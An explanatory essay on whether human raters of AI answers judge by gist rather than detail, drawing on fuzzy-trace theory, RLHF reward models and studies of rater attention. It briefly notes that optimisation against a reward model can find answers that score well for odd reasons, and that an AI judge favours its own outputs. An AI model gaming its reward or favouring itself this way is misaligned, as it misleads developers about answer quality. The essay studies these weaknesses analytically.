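# Whether preference raters judge AI responses by gist, and what that rewards

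## How are AI answers rated, and what does judging by gist mean?

Preference raters are people who compare or score AI models' answers, either for pay or as ordinary users of a product. Developers use these judgements to train or evaluate models. Since the 1980s, the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd have developed fuzzy-trace theory, an account of how people remember and reason. They argue that readers take in both the exact content of a text and its gist, or bottom-line meaning, and that adults usually rely on the gist when they judge or decide. The theory wasn't designed to describe AI raters, but if it applies to them, the details of an answer could carry less weight in training than its main point.

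### One rating task

A rater sees the question "Who won Euro 2024?", about the men's European football championship, and two answers. The first is that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and the second is that England won on 14 July in Berlin. In fact, Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so the first answer contains two errors and the second contains one.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave this example to the raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons built at the chip maker NVIDIA. They told raters to prefer the Spain answer because the user mainly wanted to know who won. Raters were to weigh the overall impact of the errors instead of counting them.

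The rater first decides whether the task is fit to rate, and skips it if, say, the user wants medical advice or a 10,000-word essay. Next, the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness, ticks boxes such as "Contains incorrect information", and justifies the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. In the pairwise comparison that follows, the rater calls one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, or declares that neither is valid, and explains why in 10 to 50 words. Raters may look up facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools. The two answers average about 1,700 characters each and the preceding conversation about 2,600, so each comparison involves reading roughly a thousand words.

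Raters also get an order of priorities. Overall helpfulness comes first and determines the strength of the preference. Correctness comes next, then clarity, which includes formatting. Length and complexity should normally matter only as tie-breakers. A rater should choose "much better" when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, and also when the two differ greatly in readability and formatting.

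More than 6,400 people took part. Those rating science questions had a relevant degree, and those rating coding questions had worked in software. Three to five people rated each pair of responses independently. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Agreement among the remaining ratings was high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), though they acknowledge that the filtering helped to produce it. High agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, since three raters can all overlook the same wrong date.

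The written justifications give some idea of what raters had in mind. About 49% contained a word linked to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", about as many contained one linked to clarity or structure, and 31% contained one linked to length. These counts miss reasons that raters phrased in other words, and the reason a rater writes down afterwards may not be why they made the choice.

### From choices to a trained model

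A developer cannot ask a person about every answer that a model produces in training. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model that learns from the collected choices to predict which answers raters will favour. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

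Here r(A) is the score, a single number, that the reward model gives answer A as a reply to the prompt, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

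A developer fits the scores by taking a language model, adding a layer that outputs one number, a score r, and showing it pairs of answers in which a rater has picked a winner. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss is only 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, but 2.13 when it scores it two points below, which leads to a much stronger correction.

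This step uses very little of the rater's work. Even when raters used a finer scale, developers have often kept only which answer won, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers practice up to 2026. Wang and colleagues scale the loss by the strength of the preference, so they keep slightly more information. Neither method uses the rater's reason for the choice, so a rater who checked the date and one who liked the layout contribute the same data point if they prefer the same answer equally strongly. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

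Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then puts the reward model in the rater's place. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely in future. Wang and colleagues had the model write four answers per prompt and used a method that compares each answer's score with the average of the other three. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is roughly

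r(answer) − β × (distance from the starting model)

with β, the weight of the penalty, at 0.01 in this case. The penalty limits how far the model can go in search of answers that score well for odd reasons. It does not correct the scores themselves.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on human choices in the English part of their data. They then used it to train Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, raising its score from 8.29 to 9.24 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn test conversations. GPT-4 Turbo gave the scores as an AI judge, meaning a language model used in place of a human rater.

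### Where people still do the rating

That mixture is typical, and by 2026 a good part of the feedback that models receive involves no rater. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or check whether a response follows simple instructions. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can automatically produce a training pair for this request by generating one poem with the constraint in the prompt and one without, then labelling the first as the winner.

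Such checks work for only a limited range of answers. No program can verify that a story is engaging, an example Wang and colleagues use to explain why human feedback still matters. AI judges can rate some of the answers that programs can't check, and several well-known preference datasets contain GPT-4's choices instead of people's, though GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

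Professional human raters still produce preference data for the most popular models, and a small six-week order can cost about $500,000. Chat products also collect ratings from users, by showing some of them two answers and asking which they prefer, or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Depending on the product, the company may train on these clicks or only use them to compare models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, and developers use this kind of comparison for evaluation. Arena visitors and chat users may not have instructions like NVIDIA's, so findings about trained, paid raters may not apply to them, and vice versa.

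Human judgement probably matters most where there is no automatic check. A reply to a prompt with no single correct answer can still be full of dates and figures that are right or wrong, and the rater may be the only one in a position to notice the errors.

### Two memories of the same text

According to fuzzy-trace theory, as Reyna (2012) describes it in *A new intuitionism*, people encode the verbatim detail of a text (its exact words and numbers) and its gist separately and at roughly the same time, and neither memory is a degraded copy of the other. Earlier psychologists who studied language commonly assumed instead that people extract the meaning of a sentence from its wording and then discard the wording.

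Some of the evidence comes from cases in which people take in only meaning or only surface form. If an experimenter flashes the word "doctor" too briefly for anyone to identify it, people still respond faster to "nurse" afterwards, so they have picked up some of its meaning. Nonsense syllables have no meaning to store, so people can remember only their surface form, and that memory soon fades.

The theory's second core claim is that verbatim memory generally fades sooner than gist. The third is that people form several gists of the same information, from crude to fine, and adults tend to reason with the simplest one that distinguishes between the options. For quantities, they start with some versus none, move to more versus less if that doesn't separate the options, and make finer distinctions only if they have to. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, calls this tendency the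 fuzzy-processing preference.

Reyna argues that people represent information in memory even while it is in front of them, and reason from that representation. This matters for any application to rating, because both answers stay on the rater's screen and a theory of forgetting alone would explain little.

### A memory experiment

In the experiments that separated the two memories, a child hears simple sentences such as "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table", and later has to say whether "The bird is under the table" was among them. The child never heard that sentence, but it follows from the other two. A child who remembers the wording should therefore reject it, while one who remembers only the situation will find it familiar.

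Reyna and Kiernan (1994), in *Development of Gist Versus Verbatim Memory in Sentence Recognition*, tested children's memory for sentences about spatial and other ordered relationships, immediately and again after a week. The test sentences were true or false, used original or new wording, and either restated a premise or drew an inference. In the first experiment, the children had to accept only sentences they had actually received. Their memory for a pair of sentences was statistically independent of whether they also "recognised" the true inference from it, and changes such as the week's delay pushed the two in opposite directions. If gist came out of verbatim memory, the first should have predicted the second.

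In the second experiment, Reyna and Kiernan told the children to go by meaning. Acceptance of the original sentences and of the inferences was no longer independent but went together, because the instructions changed which memory the children drew on. Looking back on this work, Reyna reports that the same link appears after a week even for original sentences and their paraphrases, because by then people use gist to accept both.

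A test with word lists shows how common such errors can be. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* reviews a procedure in which people study 12 to 15 related words, such as "note", "sound" and "piano", but not the word that connects them, "music". On a later recognition test, they accept "music" nearly as often as the words they studied, 81% of the time in one experiment. Researchers who explain memory by association would attribute this to links between individual words rather than to an understood theme. Reyna objects that simple association does not predict how stable such false memories are over time.

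These experiments are good evidence that memory for meaning and memory for wording can vary independently. They are weaker evidence about how people judge text they can still see, because participants could no longer see the sentences and words when they were tested.

### A decision experiment

The main evidence on how people reason with the facts in view comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Program A saves 200 people. Program B has a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving no one. Most people choose A. Another group reads about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people die. Under B, there is a 1/3 probability that nobody dies and a 2/3 probability that 600 people do. Most people in this group choose B. The expected number of survivors is 200 in every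 case, since 1/3 × 600 = 200.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this framing effect by the way people perceive numbers: each additional life saved or lost makes less of an impression than the one before, which favours the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. Reyna and Brainerd (1991), in *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, explained it by the gist of each choice. The first is between saving some people and saving some or none, and the sure option is attractive because saving some is better than saving none. The second is between some people dying for sure and a possibility that none die, which makes the gamble attractive.

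If the framing effect depended on how people perceive quantities, removing the numbers should have shrunk or eliminated it. Reyna and Brainerd replaced the numbers with vague phrases, and the effect grew. In one version, people chose between saving some people for certain and a gamble with some probability of saving some and some probability of saving none. Without any numbers, 10% chose the gamble when the options were about lives saved and 86% when they were about deaths. When only the outcomes or only the probabilities were vague, 36% to 40% chose the gamble when the options were about lives saved and 73% to 75% when they were about deaths.

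Another version of the experiment kept the numbers but drew attention to one part of the gamble by mentioning only that part in the options. The introduction gave the rest, so participants still had all the facts. When the options mentioned only the 1/3 chance of saving 600 people, the framing effect largely disappeared. When they mentioned only the 2/3 chance of saving no one, which emphasizes the contrast between saving some people and saving none, the effect grew. Reyna reports that other researchers have replicated this pattern in several languages.

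The exact numbers still affect people's choices. If program B offers a 1/3 chance of saving 630 people instead of 600, its expected value rises to 210, and the preference for the sure option weakens, more in some people than in others. Reyna takes this to mean that verbatim processing happens alongside gist processing and influences the choice, but usually doesn't decide it.

This part of the theory is disputed. On one rival account, readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so they may be reasoning with quantities, though not the ones the experimenter intended. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some versions described both options in full, so the sure option in the disease problem gave both the number of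 people saved and the number not saved. Both options then include some people who are saved and some who are not, so the contrast between some and none no longer favours either. Fuzzy-trace theory therefore predicts no framing effect, but the effect persisted. An earlier study by DeKay and a colleague found the same, although versions of the theory still predicted the overall pattern of choices well. The contrast between some and none probably explains only part of the framing effect.

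### Gist is not polish

Reyna and Brainerd use "gist" to mean understood meaning, which depends on context and knowledge. For example, a 20% chance of rain is low, but a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. Judging by gist in this sense does not mean skimming an answer or falling for one that is smooth and confident. Reyna finds that people rely on gist more as they grow from childhood to adulthood, and regards relying on it as an advanced way of thinking. People who lack understanding, such as patients who have just received a rare diagnosis, fall back on the literal words.

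Tone, layout, length and fluency (how easily a text reads) are separate from gist, though they may well sway a rater. Together with gist, they make up the overall impression, meaning whatever drives a single global judgement. A preference for neater bullet points is not evidence of judging by gist, and a study showing that raters reward length or confidence does not by itself confirm the theory. To confirm it, an experimenter would have to vary meaning and detail separately, as Reyna and her colleagues did with sentences and numbers. No such experiment on preference raters appears to have been published.

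Judging by gist can also give the right result. In the football example, the gist of one answer is that Spain won and of the other that England did, so a rater who took in nothing else would make the choice that Wang and colleagues recommend. A pair in which both answers name Spain but only one has the right city is harder to judge this way.

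## What would a rater who relies on gist notice, and what would be missed?

Fuzzy-trace theory describes several levels of gist and which ones people rely on, so it predicts fairly specifically which errors a rater will notice. A rater should usually notice an error that changes the main point, but often overlook one that changes only a number or a name, as when two answers name the same winner but different cities. The theory's prediction about errors doesn't establish whether smooth or confident answers benefit when raters rely on gist.

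### Levels of gist

The categorical level of gist distinguishes some from none, a distinction that mostly explained people's choices in the disease problem. Next is the ordinal level, which distinguishes more from less, followed by exact values. Text also has levels, which in Reyna's account run from the meaning of a word, through inferences that combine several sentences, to conclusions that also draw on knowledge of the world.

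In *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, Broniatowski and Reyna (2016) turned these levels into a formula. Their example is a choice between $180 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $250 and a 10% chance of nothing. At the categorical level, the choice is between getting some money and getting either some or none, which favours the sure option. At the ordinal level, the gamble offers more money but a lower chance of it, so neither option is clearly better. At the exact level, the gamble is worth 0.9 × $250 = $225 on average, more than the sure $180.

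Broniatowski and Reyna treat each level as casting a vote: −1 for the sure option, +1 for the gamble, 0 for neither. The probability of choosing the gamble is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·x + b)))

where x is the list of three votes, a is the list of weights on them, and b is a person's general taste for risk. The function is the same one that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability. Here the votes are −1, 0 and +1. With equal weights they cancel, so a slight taste for risk (b = 0.25) decides the matter, and 56% of people should take the gamble.

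If people stopped at the simplest gist that settles the choice, they would choose the $180 without multiplying. But in the formula, all the levels operate in parallel, and exact values can offset the categories, particularly for people who are good with numbers. A rater might therefore give some weight to a wrong figure even when the main point favours the answer that contains it.

Broniatowski and Reyna (2018), in *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory*, tested a fuller version against published experiments on framing and a related puzzle about gambles. It correctly predicted the results of 82 of 88 pairs of studies. This is a good record, but DeKay points out that the finer levels rarely matter in framing problems, because the options usually have equal expected values. Success on these problems therefore mostly tests the categorical level, and is weaker evidence about when people go on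 to exact details, which matters most for rating.

Another problem, which Mar and Liu (2022) raise in *From Cognitive to Computational Modeling*, is that someone has to decide by hand which categories apply to each choice before the model can predict anything. The obvious categories for gambles are "some money" and "no money", but an AI answer of several paragraphs could have more than one plausible gist. A researcher who chose among them after seeing the ratings could explain almost any result.

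### A refund policy

Suppose a shop gives refunds for goods returned within 14 days but doesn't take back opened software. A customer asks the shop's chatbot about returning something, and a rater who can read the policy compares two replies. Answer A says, in warm, flowing prose, that the customer has 30 days to return anything they aren't happy with. Answer B is plainer and correctly says that the limit is 14 days and that the shop doesn't accept opened software.

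How easily a rater would notice this depends on the customer.

| The customer has | Answer A implies | Answer B implies | Coarsest level at which the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened headphones, bought 10 days ago | Refund | Refund | Ordinal: a longer or shorter time limit |
| Unopened headphones, bought 20 days ago | Refund | No refund | Categorical: refund or no refund |
| Opened software, bought 10 days ago | Refund | No refund | Categorical: refund or no refund |

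For the headphones bought 10 days ago, both answers amount to "yes, you can return them", which is correct, so a rater has no reason to prefer either at the categorical level. At the ordinal level, the rater can see that 30 days is longer than 14, but has to compare the answers with the policy to know which is correct. Remembering the policy as "about two weeks" would be enough to reject 30 days. If answer A had said 15 days instead, the rater would need to remember the exact number.

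The same wrong number is much easier to catch when the customer bought the headphones 20 days ago, because it turns a "no" into a "yes". Even then, the rater has to work out what each answer means for this customer. If answer B only states the rule, a hurried rater may not infer the "no".

It is harder to say whether a rater who relies on gist would notice the missing exclusion, because the theory alone doesn't determine which categories the rater uses. A rater who sorts policies into those with exceptions and those without would notice it for any customer. A rater who thinks only about whether the customer gets a refund would notice it for the software but not for the headphones.

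The levels also don't determine which answer the rater will like. In the formal model, people choose by applying values from long-term memory, such as "saving lives is good", to whatever gist they have formed. An option wins at the ordinal level if it is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one. Answer A offers more time and fewer exceptions, so a rater who values generosity would prefer it on both counts, while a rater who values agreement with the policy would prefer B on both. Instructions like NVIDIA's, which put correctness near the top, push raters towards valuing agreement with the policy. A chat user who clicks on the nicer of two replies may be judging by generosity.

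Seeing both answers together may also help raters notice errors. People who see a decision problem in both its gain and loss versions tend to make their two choices consistent, especially if they enjoy thinking hard. Broniatowski and Reyna borrow an argument from Kahneman and a colleague that such designs lead people to focus on whatever the experimenter has varied. Similarly, a rater who sees "30 days" beside "14 days" has a reason to look at the policy. A rater who gives a thumbs-up to answer A alone, or who compares two answers that both say 30 days, has no such prompt. If this is right, pairwise comparison should expose errors that appear in only one answer but do little about errors that appear in both.

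### From gist to polish

The formula so far has no term for answer A's smooth prose. One could include it in b, which represents a taste for risk in gambles and could represent a taste for polish in answers. Suppose a rater registers only the bottom line, which counts as +1 when it favours B, and A's polish counts as −0.5. If the customer bought the headphones 20 days ago, the bottom line favours B, and the chance of choosing B is 62%, compared with 73% without the polish term. If the customer bought them 10 days ago, the bottom lines are the same, and polish lowers the chance from 50% to 38%.

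These weights are invented, and Broniatowski and Reyna fitted their model to choices between gambles, not ratings. But the example shows that judging by gist removes a consideration that would have counted against the polished answer, so any liking for polish that a rater already has is more likely to decide the choice. Judging by gist doesn't create that liking, so someone who argues that gist-based rating rewards fluency or confidence needs separate evidence that raters have it.

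A common hypothesis is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Red and blue lettering was easy to see, and green, yellow and light blue were harder. The students judged statements true more often when the lettering was easy to see.

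Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, explain this through familiarity. Familiar text is easier to read, so people take ease of reading as a sign that they have met a claim before, even when the ease comes from the lettering. They then assume that other people probably believe the claim, which makes it seem more likely to be true.

The effect of colour was small from the start, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be real. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found in two experiments that people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with earlier ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

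Repetition, which also makes text easier to process, has better support. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for small studies tending to report larger effects, and it varied considerably with the instructions people received when they first saw a statement. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, report no such effect when people focus on accuracy while processing the statements.

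That last result suggests the effect may not apply to paid raters, who are told to judge correctness. They also read most answers only once. If both answers in a pair make the same false claim, reading it twice could still make the rater more likely to believe it, but this would not favour either answer.

Studies of lettering and repetition give some reason to expect that ease of reading affects belief, though the evidence from lettering is now weak. But lettering and repetition are poor proxies for well-written or confident prose. Experiments that vary how confident an AI answer sounds test more directly whether raters reward confidence.

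### Wrong details that fit

People can also miss errors even when polish doesn't sway them. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People usually answer "two", even when they know the Ark was Noah's. This effect, called the Moses illusion, disappears if the question names Nixon instead of Moses.

When Song and Schwarz reviewed the research, the best-supported explanation was that people check a question in two stages. They first compare it roughly with what they know, and inspect it closely only if the match is poor. Moses passes the rough comparison because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure to whom God gave commands involving water, while Nixon fails it. Telling people that a question may contain an error, or even asking them to look for one, does not eliminate the illusion.

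Later work has confirmed that the Moses illusion is hard to get rid of. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) ran four experiments with 914 people, who could choose "can't be answered" as a response. The illusion persisted, and offering money for correct answers made little difference. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the illusion as very robust and driven largely by how closely the wrong word relates to the right one.

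In the refund example, a wrong "30 days" is easy to miss, as Moses is, because many shops do give 30 days. Almost any rater would notice "30 years", as they would Nixon. Whether raters notice a wrong number may therefore depend less on how far it is from the truth than on whether it sounds plausible there.

The illusion is consistent with the idea that people read for meaning, but it doesn't favor fuzzy-trace theory over the two-stage explanation, which requires only a rough match and doesn't assume separate memories for gist and wording. It is relevant to raters because it occurs while the text is in front of the reader, even among people who know the right answer. The sentence and word-list experiments left open whether anything similar happens outside a memory test. However, the participants were answering questions, and a rater with a search engine and instructions to check facts has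 a better chance of catching the error.

Song and Schwarz tested whether the illusion is related to ease of reading. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either a plain black font or a harder-to-read grey script font. With the plain font, 15 of 17 answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 with the script font. In a second experiment, they asked 60 students "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?", where the right name is Jonah. With the plain font, 47% gave an answer such as "whale", compared with 23% with the script font.

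This result does not necessarily mean that easy-to-read text hides its own errors, because the harder font made the students doubt their first answer whether it was right or wrong. On an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives, the share who correctly said Switzerland in the first experiment fell from 88% with the plain font to 53% with the script font. If the same applied to rating, a clumsily written answer would lose credit for its correct claims as well as its false ones, so a well-written answer would have an advantage even if both were equally accurate.

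The evidence for this is limited to 92 students and two trick questions, and a similar finding has not held up well when repeated. An earlier experiment suggested that hard-to-read fonts help people solve counterintuitive maths problems. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a large repeat of a test with logic problems that also found essentially no effect. These are different tasks, so they don't refute Song and Schwarz, but the Moses illusion itself is much better supported than the claim that easy-to-read fonts strengthen it.

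### Other reasons a rater might miss an error

A rater who prefers answer A may not be relying on gist. The simplest alternative is that the rater made little effort, skimming both answers and picking one. That rater should miss errors in both the main point and the details, and more time or better pay should help with both. Reyna reports that even a heavy mental load doesn't impair gist-based reasoning, so a rushed rater who relies on gist should still get the main point right but lose track of the numbers. Money also has only a small effect on the Moses illusion, which suggests that more effort alone doesn't reliably help people notice errors that fit the topic.

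Raters may also miss an error because they lack the relevant knowledge. A rater may see "30 days", remember it perfectly, and not know that it is wrong. If so, supplying the policy should solve the problem, and expertise would help with errors of every kind. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts instead that experts rely more on gist, so they might be very good at spotting important errors but no better than other raters at spotting unimportant ones.

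The halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of others, can also influence the rater. Here the rater scores answer A higher on correctness because they like its warm tone. This can happen even when the rater has noticed the wrong number. An experimenter can detect the effect by rewriting the answer's style, leaving its facts alone, and seeing whether the correctness score changes.

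Finally, the rater may have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common, drawing on decades of surveys in which people gave opinions they didn't hold. They looked for raters who had scored the same reply more than once in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies. One person had given "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

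The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical reply to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 25 to the person having no preference, mostly because the content gave them nothing to have a preference about. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings or confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. The 25 cases with no preference are 57% of the inconsistent cases, so that figure doesn't apply to ratings in general.

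In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. This counts against the idea that raters judge by gist, since two prompts with the same meaning should then get similar scores. The technical wording of one version could have kept the rater from seeing what it meant, but this would need independent evidence.

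Ghafouri and colleagues considered whether low effort explains the inconsistencies, but report that they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. The inconsistencies also do not simply cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

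They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The refund pair has a right answer and a policy to check it against, so having no preference is a less likely explanation there than for a greeting or a political question. That explanation is more plausible when both answers are acceptable and the rater still has to choose one.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

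No experiment appears to have changed the meaning and the details of an answer separately while keeping its style the same. A researcher could start with a correct reply to the customer who bought headphones 10 days ago and make two altered copies. One copy would change "14 days" to "30 days", so the reply would still correctly say that the customer can return them. The other would change "you can return them" to "you can't return them". Each edit affects only a word or two, so raters couldn't detect it from length or tone. Raters would then compare the correct reply with one of the copies.

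To answer Mar and Liu's objection, a separate group would first write down the main point of each version in one sentence, so that the gist is settled before anyone sees a rating. The researcher would also have to match the edits for plausibility, since an absurd wrong number would be easy to catch for the same reason that Nixon is.

Immediately after the choice, the replies would disappear and the raters would take an unexpected memory test. The test would include the sentence they had read, a paraphrase of it, and a version with a different number. As in Reyna and Kiernan's experiments, some raters would accept only sentences they had seen, and others would accept anything with the same meaning. The explanations predict different results on this test.

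| Explanation | Only the number is wrong | The bottom line is wrong | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on gist | Raters often choose the wrong reply | Raters choose the correct reply | Good for meaning; memory for the number doesn't predict the choice |
| Low effort | Raters often choose the wrong reply | Raters often choose the wrong reply | Poor for meaning and number |
| Lack of knowledge | Raters choose correctly only if they have the policy | Raters choose correctly only if they have the policy | Can be good for both |
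| Halo effect | The more polished reply gains | The more polished reply gains | Can be good for both |
| No real preference | Choices change on repetition | Choices change on repetition | Little connection with the choice |

Three additions would make the test more informative. Showing the policy on screen to only half of the raters would isolate the effect of not knowing it. Repeating some pairs later with the two replies in swapped positions would help identify raters whose choices are unstable. Adding pairs in which one reply is more polished but the facts are the same would measure any halo effect.

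The most informative result would be that raters who have the policy and remember reading "30 days" still choose that reply about as often as raters who don't remember it. Neither forgetting the number nor failing to read it could explain this. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this result if people judge by gist even when they have the exact detail available. If the raters who remembered the number nearly always rejected the reply, the problem would lie in what people take in, and records of which parts of an answer they had looked at would help to explain it.

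The memory test can surprise each person only once. After that, raters know that details matter and will probably read differently, so the study would need many people who each judge a few pairs before the test, instead of a small team working through hundreds.

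## How much of an answer do raters read and remember?

A rater who doesn't penalize a wrong number may not have read it, or may have read it and then forgotten or ignored it. Several recent studies record where raters look, and one tests what they remember of their own choices. The recordings suggest that raters often don't read the later parts of an answer, but the evidence on memory is harder to interpret. None of these researchers planted errors in the answers, so their results don't directly show how many errors raters miss.

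### What raters look at

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to compare pairs of AI answers. The interface blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's movements recorded what each person read and for how long. Earlier psychology experiments had found that this method gives results similar to eye tracking.

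The 1,000 pairs came from a public dataset of helpfulness ratings that Anthropic released in 2022. After de Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth, a prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words in total. Each participant judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. Participants were instructed to read carefully but as normally as possible.

A word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, people read 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompts. Readers spend almost no time on words such as "a" and "the", so the words that didn't count as read were not necessarily ignored. Eye tracking gave a similar figure in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025). As 24 people read and compared short answers in a laboratory, their eyes did not stop on about half of the words.

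The position of unread words is more informative than their number, because words like "the" occur throughout a text. In the mouse recordings, people rarely skipped words near the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often form a judgement partway through.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, found something similar when they used webcams to estimate where raters were looking on the screen. The raters, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online tasks, asked AI models at least three questions about a topic and rated the answers singly or in pairs. With short answers, they soon reached the end and went back over what they had read. With longer ones, they spent more of their time on the early part. Some workers read steadily to the end, while others barely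 read the answer at all.

The webcam data probably understate how many people barely read. Chang and colleagues flagged 39 of their 83 workers for looking too little at the answers or viewing too few of the characters, and removed 24 of those 39 after checking the workers' written summaries. The remaining workers are more careful than the original group, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. The gaze estimates are also rough, because workers could start with a calibration accuracy of only 70%. The workers also had little reason to look for mistakes. They had probably heard of the topics but didn't know them well, and Chang and colleagues note that popular models seldom make errors that would be obvious to such users.

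Still, two quite different methods both show that the beginning of a long answer gets more attention than the end. In the refund example, suppose an answer opened with the 14-day limit and mentioned the exclusion for opened software only in its last sentence. A rater who stopped early would give it no credit for the exclusion, and an answer that left the exclusion out would look just as good. This could happen even if the rater didn't judge by gist, because they never read the detail. The problem may be worse with longer texts. The answers that NVIDIA's raters compared were roughly twice as long as these, though those raters also had to justify their scores in writing, which may have made them read further.

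### Which answer gets more attention

People pay less attention to the answer they reject. De Langis and colleagues found that they skipped an average of 21.7 words in that answer and 15.6 in the one they chose. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 55% figure, which would leave about 60 words unread in a typical answer, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison between chosen and rejected answers is more useful than either number alone.

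People reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% and the other answer in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters prefer to confirm that their choice is good rather than that the alternative is bad. If so, a weak opening could badly hurt an answer, since the rater may never reach a correct and useful detail further down.

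Chang and colleagues also found that the further people read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. A statistical model that used mouse and gaze data predicted 64% of choices between two answers, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. It isn't clear whether people read on because they already like an answer, or like it because they have read more of it.

In the laboratory study, readers spent more time per word on rejected answers, which seems to point the other way, but the difference was only 0.2 standard deviations. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset, not from the choices of the 24 people whose eyes they tracked. Software that predicts eye movements from the text alone also predicted more time per word on the rejected answers, though the difference was smaller. Some of the effect therefore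 probably comes from the wording of the answers rather than from how the readers judged them.

### Does skimming make ratings worse?

In the mouse recordings, pairs of raters who disagreed had read about as much as pairs who agreed, an average of 57% of the words against 58%. This suggests that skimming did not make the ratings unreliable. The raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, so their disagreements look more like hesitation over a close call than carelessness.

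This is some evidence against the view that skimming spoils ratings, but agreement is a limited measure of rating quality, since two raters who both stop before the last paragraph will both miss an error in it. Agreement was also low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The participants matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

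Raters who agreed had mostly focused on different words. For each pair of raters, de Langis and colleagues calculated the share of words that both had focused on, out of all the words that either had. It averaged 16% for pairs who agreed and 13% for pairs who didn't. Raters who focus on different words but make the same choice may have understood the same main point, as fuzzy-trace theory would suggest. However, stray pointer movements would also keep the overlap low.

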